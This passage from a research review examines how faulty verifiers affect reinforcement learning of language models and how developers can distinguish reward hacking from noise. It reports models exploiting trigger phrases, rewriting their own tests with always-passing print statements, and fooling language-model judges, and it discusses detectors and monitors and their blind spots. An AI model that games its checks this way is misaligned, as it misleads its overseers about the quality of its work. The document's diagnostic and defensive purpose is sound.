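Suppose half the answers to every problem are correct. A correct answer then has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If 60% of the answers containing some phrase are correct, the phrase has a conditional advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

To test the idea, the researchers trained OLMo about 60 times. For each run, they chose a different three-token phrase and used a verifier that passed any answer containing it. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. The table gives four examples.

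| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase at each addition, with correct arithmetic |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase along with correct working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To answer correctly without the phrase |
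| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt without answering |

A phrase that tends to appear in good answers spreads even if it starts out rare, because learning to answer correctly makes it more common. Once every answer contains it, accuracy levels off. If a phrase tends to appear in bad answers and is common at first, training reinforces both the phrase and the bad behaviour. If it is rare at first, the policy drops it while learning to answer correctly, so the flaw in the verifier does no harm.

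This is a plausible explanation of why "python" was worse than "Certainly", but it would be hard to use for prediction. It comes from one model on one task, and a fairly small difference in frequency separates the harmless phrase from the disastrous one. Computing the conditional advantage also requires knowing the trigger and having correct marks for a sample of answers, and a developer who had both could probably fix the verifier instead.

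Collapse also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned a false pass only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely. Qwen started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. A correct answer always earns the full reward, so an unreliable trigger should stop being the better strategy once honest attempts succeed more often than the trigger does.

### False negatives

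Systematic false negatives mostly had the same effect as random noise. When the verifier rejected correct answers containing the common formula marker, both models first stopped using the marker and then learned normally. Rejecting correct answers *without* the marker was just as harmless for Qwen but left OLMo about 9 points behind the clean run.

Even the verifier that pushed Qwen to answer in Chinese by rejecting correct answers in English only caused a longer delay. OLMo got past it by inserting repetitive English words into its answers, which made the language detector misclassify them.

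A policy can only do this if it can get around the error. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every answer in a subject, the policy gets no useful signal there and cannot learn it. False negatives from real verifiers can also harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Xu and colleagues in which a rule-based checker's false negatives slowed early learning and reduced the final score to 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the errors were repaired.

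### Occasional access to a perfect verifier

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the perfect verifier for some training steps and the faulty one for the rest. Using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. For "python", this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect verifier every second step.

In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working, and the faulty verifier's false positive rate still rose to 100%. Since the faulty verifier then passed everything, training steps that used it gave no useful signal, and all the useful learning came from the perfect verifier. A developer who used this method would get a more accurate model, but the verifier would still be broken and the model would still use the trigger that exploits it.

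### Errors in real verifiers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four mathematics checkers by rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. For two of the checkers, most failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. These are systematic false negatives, and most policies should learn to avoid them.

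One checker also had a systematic false positive. It accepted any number within 0.01% of the right answer, so it passed every answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more (such as 10,001 for 10,000) and none when it was smaller. Xin did not train a model on these checkers, but Egashira and colleagues' instruction-tuned model plateaued at the same 0.01% tolerance.

Language-model judges tend to make more dangerous errors. Plesner and colleagues replaced their test suite with a model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for the clean run. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 70.4%, and the policy then got worse while the judge kept giving it higher scores. This looks like gaming, but the researchers did not identify an exploit, and each result comes from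 a single run.

Other researchers have seen what the policy exploited. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer. In another, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Exploitable false positives lead to plateaus or collapse, random errors mostly slow learning, and systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit, such as those from leaky test suites, reduce accuracy gradually or have limited effects. This resolves much of the apparent conflict between papers that call noisy rewards harmless and papers that call them destructive. The best-known paper that calls them destructive used wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes, which are not random.

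Researchers have tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. For example, the formulas that correct rewards for known error rates assume random flips, and nobody has tried them against an exploit. Only seven of the studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during actual training, each on one task or a few models. A developer therefore cannot tell from this evidence what happens when most of these remedies are applied to the wrong kind of error.

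### Why random rewards sometimes raise scores

When a reward has nothing to do with correctness, J is 0 and the policy should not improve. But when Rulin Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards in 2025, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on a newer test, AIME 2025.

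Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which caps each update in proportion to an output's current probability and so restricts unlikely outputs more than likely ones. Even random rewards can then strengthen a behavior the model already has, in this case reasoning in a code-like style, which happens to help Qwen with mathematics.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Gupta and Joshi report that the model could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated calculation problems that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

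Memorisation does not seem to explain all the gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards also helped Llama on some logic tasks it was already good at, while neither Llama nor Qwen benefited on harder ones. It concludes that the benefit depends on how well the model already fits the task. Gupta and Joshi also cite evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains. They consider the question open because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

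In all these explanations, training brings out something the model could already do, and that can raise a score substantially. Egashira and colleagues tested a Qwen model without training it. It got 20.6% of arithmetic problems right at the standard sampling setting, and 53.3% when they made it favour its likelier words more strongly. A large gain on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the reward contained any information about correctness.

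The dispute affects the rest of the evidence too, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and several of the main results come from a single training run. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained a policy on a faulty verifier for agentic work, such as long tasks that use tools.

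## How to tell gaming from noise in a training run

In most of the experiments above, researchers planted the errors themselves and could mark every output correctly, so they knew which kind of error they had. A developer with a real training run usually has only a log of the problems, the policy's outputs and the verifier's verdicts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proved that no analysis of such a log is guaranteed to show whether any accepted outputs are wrong, which ones are wrong, or how to make them rarer without losing correct ones.

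### What a training log cannot show

The proof compares two worlds with the same observed rewards but different correct answers, an approach Everitt and colleagues used for corrupted rewards. Suppose a verifier accepts both short and long programs for some task. In one world only the short programs are correct, and in the other only the long ones are. Training uses only the verdicts, so two runs with the same starting policy and random numbers, one in each world, make the same update at every step. Their logs are identical, even if they include the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

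Moya and colleagues first compare a world where every accepted output is right with one where some are wrong. The log is the same in both, so a monitor that reads only the log raises an alarm equally often in each, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Knowing that some outputs are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. In the example's two worlds, any guess about a particular program is right in one and wrong in the other, so the monitor is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

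Attempts to control the errors fail because of the same swap. An update that reduces the number of long programs makes mistakes rarer in one world and correct programs rarer in the other. A KL penalty has the same problem because it depends on the policy and the reference model, not on which outputs are right.

The proof rules out a guarantee, but success on a particular task is still possible. Someone who reads the outputs and knows that a program should not overwrite its own tests can rule out many of the possible worlds. A useful diagnostic needs outside information like this.

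### When wrong outputs take over

Moya and colleagues also worked out when q, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, will grow. Let c, w and r be the average directions of change in the policy's parameters that make correct outputs, wrong but accepted outputs, and rejected outputs more likely. In their idealised model of training, q grows exactly when

(w − c) · (c − r) + q × ‖w − c‖² > 0.

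The first term is positive when changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones favour wrong accepted outputs even more. For example, learning to finish with a properly formatted answer might help a policy more when it copies an answer than when it works one out. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so wrong accepted outputs can grow faster as they become more common. A sufficiently negative first term prevents this growth, which is one reason outputs that exploit a verifier's flaw don't always become dominant.

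In the simplest version, the policy chooses among three outputs: one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected. The ratio of wrong accepted outputs to correct ones rises if the wrong output is currently more common than the correct one, and falls if it is less common. For example, the ratio falls if the policy starts with 30% correct and 20% wrong accepted outputs, and rises if those figures are reversed. Moya and colleagues warn that this result comes from the simple setup and need not hold for every neural network.

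A rise in q can come before any fall in accuracy. In the simulations, the verifier accepted two-thirds of outputs at the start. When 10% of the accepted outputs were wrong at first, accuracy rose throughout, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout. At 30%, accuracy rose for a while and then fell, although the reward kept rising. A developer who checked accuracy only in the early phase would have missed the decline.

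### Training with audits

To get around the limit, Moya and colleagues add audits, each of which gives the true mark for one accepted output. The training algorithm estimates which change in the parameters would make wrong accepted outputs more common, and makes the opposite change. Correct and wrong outputs depend on the same parameters, so this could make correct outputs rarer too. To prevent that, the algorithm first removes the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If acceptance stays the same and wrong accepted outputs become rarer, correct outputs must become more common.

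They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, which had to replace each of six digits with two others according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two of the 12 resulting digits. Every prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, they had trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and faulty solutions.

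| Training | Outputs accepted | Outputs correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary training | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With audits of every accepted output | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted outputs | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The last three rows are almost impossible to tell apart by acceptance rate alone. Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. Training with a simpler correction that skipped the acceptance-rate step was slower at first but did just as well in the end.

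The conditions were favourable because the audits were always right and any accepted output could be selected for one. In practice, auditors make mistakes, and some kinds of output may never be audited.

### Auditing high-scoring outputs

Audits are also the first diagnostic test. Noise and gaming can both produce a gap between reward and real performance, so the gap alone doesn't show which is present. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly treat Garrabrant's four categories as candidate diagnoses, each of which needs evidence of its own mechanism.

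The auditor should sample mainly from outputs that scored well. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which models found leftover copies of the code they were supposed to write. This happened in 12.33% of all attempts at one set of tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. A random sample of 60 attempts would have contained about 7 cases, and one of 60 rewarded attempts about 26.

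Suppose an auditor checks 60 accepted outputs and finds 12 wrong. The estimated error rate is 20%, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 60), or 5.2 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 10% to 30%.

If an audit of 60 accepted outputs finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 5%, because at that rate a sample of 60 would contain no errors 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 outputs with no errors. An exploit that appears in only 1% of outputs can still matter, as the best-of-100 example showed. But an audit of the winning answers in that example would have found the exploit quickly, because 63% of them were exploits.

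These figures assume that the outputs come from different problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's errors on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, 64 outputs from eight problems, with eight answers each, give only about as much information as 14 independent outputs, so checking one output per problem is a much better use of an auditor's time.

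If the developer knows the verifier's error rates from before training, they can calculate how many errors the audit should find if noise is the only cause. Suppose the verifier passes every correct output and a random 20% of wrong ones, and half of the policy's outputs are correct. Then 0.1/0.6, or 17%, of accepted outputs should be wrong. Finding 12 errors in 60 accepted outputs fits that prediction, but finding 30 does not. Gaming should produce an excess of errors once the policy has learned the exploit. Early in training the excess may be too small to detect, so a result that fits noise doesn't rule out gaming.

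### Scoring the same outputs again

The next test is to rescore the high-scoring outputs with an independent measurement, such as hidden tests or a human expert. If the errors are noise, the outputs should score lower the second time but still above average. In the best-of-100 example, the winning answer scores 3.55, and a second unbiased scorer with independent noise would give it 1.77 on average, compared with 0 for a random answer. An exploit scores 10 the first time and −1 the second, which is worse than a random answer.

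If the top-scoring outputs turn out to be worse than the middling ones, gaming is the likely explanation, but Gui and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen without an exploit when bad answers have noisier scores. If the original scorer has some randomness, running it again can help separate the two cases, because a lucky score will usually change while an exploit will keep getting high marks. Identical marks from a scorer with no randomness prove little, since it repeats all its mistakes.

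A developer can also reword the outputs without changing their meaning and score them again with the original reward model. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained against a reward model for reasoning steps lost 43% of its reward gain when researchers rephrased its responses. Luck averages out over many responses, so it can't explain a loss of that size. The policy had evidently learned to use wording that the reward model scored highly.

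### Patterns and growth

Random errors should fall on all kinds of wrong outputs, roughly in proportion to how common each kind is, while gaming tends to produce the same thing over and over. Gupta and Joshi report that in the runs that collapsed into empty outputs, 88% of the judge's false positives were empty.

A pattern is informative only if it is more common in the wrong outputs than in the correct ones. Suppose 9 of the 12 wrong outputs in the audit contain a certain phrase. If only 4 of the 48 correct outputs contain it, the phrase is a strong lead. If 36 of the 48 do, it is equally common in both groups, and the audit gives no reason to suspect it. The phrase could still be a trigger, since a policy can learn to add one to everything it writes, as the models trained on "Certainly" did. Comparing the outputs with those of the untrained model would reveal this.

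It helps to group the errors by what the outputs do as well as by their wording, because two programs that both look up the expected answers may share almost no code.

Clustering can show that an error is systematic without showing that the policy is exploiting it. The mathematics checker that accepted off-by-one answers above 10,000 would produce a cluster of errors on problems with large answers even if the policy had learned nothing about the flaw. To show gaming, the developer also needs to know whether the errors have become more common during training.

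If the verifier passes 20% of wrong outputs at random, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong should fall from 17% to about 5% as the policy's accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. If the policy is gaming the verifier, that share should rise along with the reward. If the errors are systematic but the policy can't exploit them, the share should stay near its level in the untrained model, as Zhang found with leaky test suites.

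The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) applied this kind of comparison to two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Only R1-Zero had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and it exploited the evaluation substantially more often on identical tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite another example, in which a weak language-model judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

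The comparison model needs to be chosen carefully, because a policy can learn an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that researchers first trained on example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained an exploit. Two of the six began exploiting the reward within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The policy is therefore also worth comparing with the model from before any training on example solutions.

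Measuring growth also takes larger samples than measuring a single rate. If one audit of 60 outputs finds 20% wrong and a later one finds 30%, the increase is 10 points, give or take 15. With 240 outputs in each audit, the margin shrinks to about 8 points, which is small enough to show that the increase is real.

### Closing the suspected loophole

Once the developer suspects a particular loophole, they can close it and rescore the current policy without further training. The reward should drop sharply if the policy relied on the loophole, and barely change if the errors were noise. The developer can then continue training for a while with the loophole closed. A gamed behaviour should fade once it no longer increases reward, although the policy may find another exploit.

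Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on LeetCode programming problems and gave them permission to rewrite the function that tested their programs, though the prompts never asked them to do so. After training, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests in 99.9% of attempts when it had permission. Without permission, it solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the same model trained without permission from the start.

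This test is most informative when the developer changes one thing at a time. *Maco-RL* also describes a set of tasks on which the reward repeatedly collapsed, partly because a language-model grader was too lenient about invalid tool use. The developers strengthened the checks, shortened the attempts and gave zero reward for malformed tool calls, and training then stayed stable for the 100 steps they report. Because the recovery followed all three changes, it doesn't show which of them mattered.

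### Comparing different scorers

Scorers of different kinds, such as a test suite, a language-model judge and a human reviewer, should disagree in different ways under noise and gaming. Under noise, each scorer's mistakes are scattered, and an output that one wrongly accepts has no special chance of being wrongly accepted by the others. If the policy is gaming one scorer, the others will tend to mark down the same outputs, and the gap between that scorer's scores and theirs will widen as training continues.

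Disagreement is therefore useful evidence, but agreement is not. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the verdicts of nine language-model judges on 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction where there was none.

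A policy can also learn to fool a scorer it never trained against. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained with reasoning models as judges. The policies' outputs also fooled a separate "gold" judge that the researchers used to measure true quality. Adding another language-model judge would be a poor way to rule this out. A human expert or a hidden test suite would provide better evidence, since it is less likely to share the flaw.

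### What automated detectors add

People can't read every output, so researchers have built detectors to pick out suspicious ones. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models against each other in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. The Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being detected. The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good responses.

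The test of the Auditor used 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with rewards above 0.85. For each score below, a higher value means the response appears better or more genuine.

| Method | Genuine responses | Exploitative responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model's score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The researchers chose only high-scoring responses, so the two reward figures were bound to be close. The result still matters because training reinforces these responses most. Among them, the reward barely distinguishes good work from exploits, while the reward model's activations contain much information that its final score leaves out.

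Someone still has to read the outputs the Auditor flags. On high-reward responses, its error rates were between 4% and 9%, depending on the task and the type of mistake. Even error rates like these would produce mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. For example, if 1% of outputs are exploits, and a detector misses 6% of them and wrongly flags 6% of the other outputs, only about one in seven flagged outputs would be an exploit.

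The Auditor also has trouble with types of exploit it wasn't trained on. A detector's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random genuine output above a random exploit, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An Auditor trained on flattery transferred fairly well to needlessly long answers, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from cheating on programming tests gave AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.62. Beigi and colleagues add that the method needs access to the reward model's internals and may miss problems that come from the human preference data.

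*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes another detector, which compares the trained policy's answers with those of the model it started from. It learns a scoring function that explains the difference, then breaks that function down into features. The features reached AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91 in picking out exploitative outputs, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for flagging high rewards. But the method needs some known examples of exploitation to identify which features are suspicious, so it is better suited to finding more cases of an exploit than to discovering the first one.

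Wu and Tang avoided this requirement by using pairs of sentences about taking or not taking shortcuts, none of them about programming. They averaged the differences between the model's internal activations on the two sentences in each pair to get a "shortcut" direction. Activity along this direction separated attempts that rewrote the tests from other attempts with an AUC of 0.97. Similar measures for wordiness, formality and code style did little better than chance. The result covers only one kind of exploit in small models.

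They also used the shortcut measure to reduce rewards during training, which cut Phi-4-mini's rate of test rewriting from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised its accuracy from 1.2% to 12.0%. But once a detector affects the reward, the policy learns to satisfy the detector too, so a developer who uses one in training should keep a different one for diagnosis.

Language models can also detect gaming by reading the policy's outputs and, in some systems, its reasoning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes instructions for a judge that scores each response from 0 to 10 for reward hacking. The judge must go by what the response does and not trust any comments or explanations in it, which is good advice for human auditors too.

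Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model detector's F1 score on artificial coding exploits rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it was shown ten attempts together instead of one. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure, with 1 as a perfect score. For exploits that a reader can recognise only from what the code means, the scores were between 0 and 0.4. In a different study they cite, an auditing agent with no information about the judge flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited the judge.

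### Why the tests need repeating

A diagnosis can go out of date because the policy changes even when the verifier doesn't. In the earlier example, from *Variation in Verification* (2025), a verifier without an answer key caught far fewer wrong answers from strong models than from weak ones. The same study found that filtering answers with a fixed GPT-4o verifier helped models of weak to medium strength most. The study compared models and did not follow a training run, and Gupta and Joshi consider it still a hypothesis that checkers with an answer key deteriorate in the same way.

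Gupta and Joshi describe a training run that gives direct evidence about rewards that come from the policy itself. The reward depended on whether an answer matched the majority of the policy's own answers. Over about 260 steps, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80% to 48%, while the average reward kept rising.

Wu and Tang found that gaming can also disappear and come back. Their models went through three phases:

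- In the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but usually included checks that their own programs failed, so they earned little reward.
- From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with limited success.
- After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that always passed.

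The pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds. An audit at step 20 would have found little exploitation and might have cleared the run just before the exploit took over. An audit of high-scoring outputs at step 5 could also have missed the problem, because most attempts to rewrite the tests had failed. A small sample of low-scoring outputs is therefore worth auditing too, especially early in training.

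Whether and when the models returned to gaming depended on how much reward they could earn honestly. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to rewriting the tests, although Llama-3.2-3B did. In another experiment, they limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to gaming. A developer should therefore test for gaming again when the problems get harder or honest progress stalls.

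It is hard to say how often to test for gaming. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in language-model judges. Policies began to exploit six of them between steps 68 and 478, and never exploited the other two. A single round of tests at step 50 would have found no exploitation in any of these runs.

### From findings to a diagnosis

| Findings | Diagnosis |
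| --- | --- |
| Errors are scattered; high-scoring outputs still beat the average when rescored; the share of wrong accepted outputs stays flat or falls | Noise |
| Errors recur on certain tasks or outputs but are no more common than in the untrained model | Systematic error that the policy is not exploiting |
| Errors share a pattern that has grown during training; closing the loophole causes a sharp drop in reward | Gaming |
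| One pattern is growing, but many other errors are scattered | Mixed |
| There are too few errors to show a pattern, or the tests disagree | Undecided |

When a run has both gaming and noise, the developer should close the exploit first, because it is more dangerous than the noise. The developer should then measure the noise again, because the first estimate included the exploit's errors. If 8 of the 12 errors in the audit came from the exploit, removing them leaves 4 errors in 52 outputs, an error rate of about 8% instead of 20%.

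If the developer can't tell whether the errors are gaming or noise, they should save the current policy and pause training before changing the reward. If the errors turn out to be noise, the pause will only have delayed training, but if the policy is gaming the reward, further training could make the problem much worse. The best use of the pause is a larger audit of about 240 accepted outputs from the current policy and 240 from an early checkpoint. If that is too expensive, the auditor can start with outputs on which two differently built scorers disagree, and add a small random sample to catch errors that both scorers share.

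## Remedies for noise: better labels, corrected rewards and ensembles

When the tests point to noise, the most direct remedy is to label the same outputs more accurately. If that is too expensive, a developer can correct the rewards using the verifier's known error rates, or combine the scores of several reward models.

### Better labels

Much of the apparent noise in a verifier consists of mistakes it repeats every time it scores the same answer, so a developer can fix the cause. Removing stray spaces and punctuation before the comparison should prevent most of the wrong rejections that Xin found in two mathematics checkers. A third checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of correct answers but accepted the rest, so it needs a better parser. Scoring the same answers again would not help with any of the three, because each checker would repeat its mistakes.

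Repeated scoring does help when the scorer is partly random, as a language-model judge usually is, and its errors are independent across runs, as in the earlier vote among three checks.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that generating many more answers to each problem did not close the accuracy gap caused by random marking errors. The test used two small Qwen2.5 models, grade-school mathematics problems and artificial errors in both directions.

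Gupta and Joshi found that correcting the answer key was the only remedy that worked for wrong reference answers. But not every wrong key does harm. According to *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, a label affects training only if the policy can produce an answer that matches it. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy's own majority answer served as the key. At the start, only 37% of the keys were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong key. The keys to correct first are therefore those that match the policy's common mistakes.

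The same approach works for weak test suites. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhang could predict which suites would reward wrong programs by checking 16 sample programs per task, and repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the undeserved reward.

Better labels can miss an exploit if people label outputs the policy produced before learning it, or if the exploit fools the labellers.

### A second verifier for rejected answers

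Rule-based mathematics checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, so a developer can save effort by re-marking only the rejections. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two large language models re-mark about 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the key, followed by formatting.

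The errors did the most damage early in training. The checker rejected every answer to about half of the problems, although the answers were all wrong for only 35% of them. The model learns nothing from a problem when all its answers get the same mark, so the errors wasted about 15% of the problems.

Xu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Rechecking them added 6% to the cost of training.

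| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, checker alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with second verifier | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with second verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

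The average gains were 2.6 and 2.8 points, but they came largely from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. Without it, the gains shrink to 0.2 and 1.6 points. But the other three tests may understate the benefit, because the researchers graded them with the same rule-based checker.

This remedy assumes that the first verifier's acceptances are sound, because the second verifier, a small model, can add acceptances but not remove them. It can also introduce a new exploit. If the policy finds a trigger that fools the small model, the stricter first verifier can't block the reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that the small model's false positive rate is unreported. They also describe another study in which a similar combination gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. When the researchers in that study trained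 against a judge they had fine-tuned, reward and true accuracy diverged at around step 450.

A developer could instead require both verifiers to accept an answer. Suppose each verifier passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, with independent errors, and the policy then finds a trigger that always fools the second verifier but not the first.

| Rule | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers rejected | J | Wrong answers passed when they contain the trigger |
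| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the first verifier alone | 10% | 20% | 0.70 | 10% |
| Accept if either accepts | 19% | 4% | 0.77 | 100% |
| Accept only if both accept | 1% | 36% | 0.63 | 10% |

Accepting an answer when either verifier approves it works better against noise, but requiring both to approve is safer against the exploit. Neither rule helps if the trigger causes both verifiers to accept a wrong answer.

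The choice of rule also depends on the training algorithm. In *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, Budianu and Bejar examine an algorithm that gives rare successes extra weight. When K of N answers pass, each pass gets a weight of (N − K)/K. A false pass therefore gets a weight of 15 if it is the only pass among 16 answers, but 1 if eight pass. With such an algorithm, the stricter rule looks more attractive on hard problems, where few answers pass.

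### Why a more accurate verifier may add little

Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a model trained to check answers, was far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify on a fixed set of answers. When used as the reward, xVerify improved the policy by only 0.8 points more than Math-Verify did.

One reason is that random errors mostly scale the updates. Under GRPO, as El Mansouri and colleagues show, the exact factor is

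J × (standard deviation of the true marks) / (standard deviation of the observed marks).

If the policy solves half its problems and the verifier randomly rejects 10% of correct answers, the updates are about 0.90 times as large as they would be with a perfect verifier. This difference matters little unless training stops early or a strong KL penalty limits how far the policy can move.

The policy can also adapt to the verifier. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to put their final answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for. Once a policy does this, a verifier that can read other formats offers much less benefit. This may explain the small gain from xVerify, although nobody seems to have tested this.

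Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is still a rough guide to how useful a judge is for training. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But a judge that worked through a checklist produced better policies than specialised reward models that were more accurate on a standard test. Before paying for a better verifier, a developer should therefore compare it with the existing one on the current policy's outputs.

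### Correcting rewards for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a verifier errs can correct its rewards so that they are right on average, without knowing which ones are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018), which predates RLVR, uses a table of how often each true reward appears as each observed reward, and inverts the table to calculate replacement rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops two corrections for verifiers that either accept or reject an answer.

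Their backward correction replaces the rewards of 1 and 0. Suppose a verifier passes 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones. Let a be the new reward for an accepted output and b the new reward for a rejected one. A correct output should earn 1 on average, and a wrong output should earn 0:

0.9a + 0.1b = 1

0.2a + 0.8b = 0

The solution is a = 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and b = −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. In general, a is (1 − false positive rate)/J and b is −(false positive rate)/J.

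GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels this correction if it is applied beforehand. For example, in a group with two accepted and two rejected outputs, the original and corrected rewards both give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Gupta and Joshi note that Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after this normalization. El Mansouri and colleagues either leave out the division or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true marks.

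Without the division, and if the same error rates apply to every problem, the backward correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or 1.43 in this example. This is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. It can recover some of what is lost to noise, especially when a strong KL penalty would have made the loss permanent. But it never changes which outputs in a group score highest, so it also increases an exploit's advantage by 43%.

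The correction becomes unstable when the verifier is poor. If the verifier passes 40% of wrong outputs and rejects half of the correct ones, J is 0.1, and the corrected rewards are 6 for a pass and −4 for a fail instead of 1 and 0, so a single wrong mark has ten times its usual effect.

The forward correction avoids this problem and needs only the false negative rate. It weights the outputs so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with perfect marks. One pair of weights that achieves this is the false negative rate for accepted outputs and the false negative rate minus 1 for rejected ones. In the first example, these are 0.1 and −0.9. The average weights are then

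correct output: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0

wrong output: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (−0.9) = −0.7

On average, training doesn't change how likely correct outputs are, and it makes wrong ones less likely. If the false positive rate were 40% instead of 20%, wrong outputs would have an average weight of −0.5, so training would still make them less likely. For the poor verifier with J = 0.1, the weights are only 0.5 and −0.5. Cai and colleagues found that the forward correction learned faster than the backward one and stayed stable under heavier noise.

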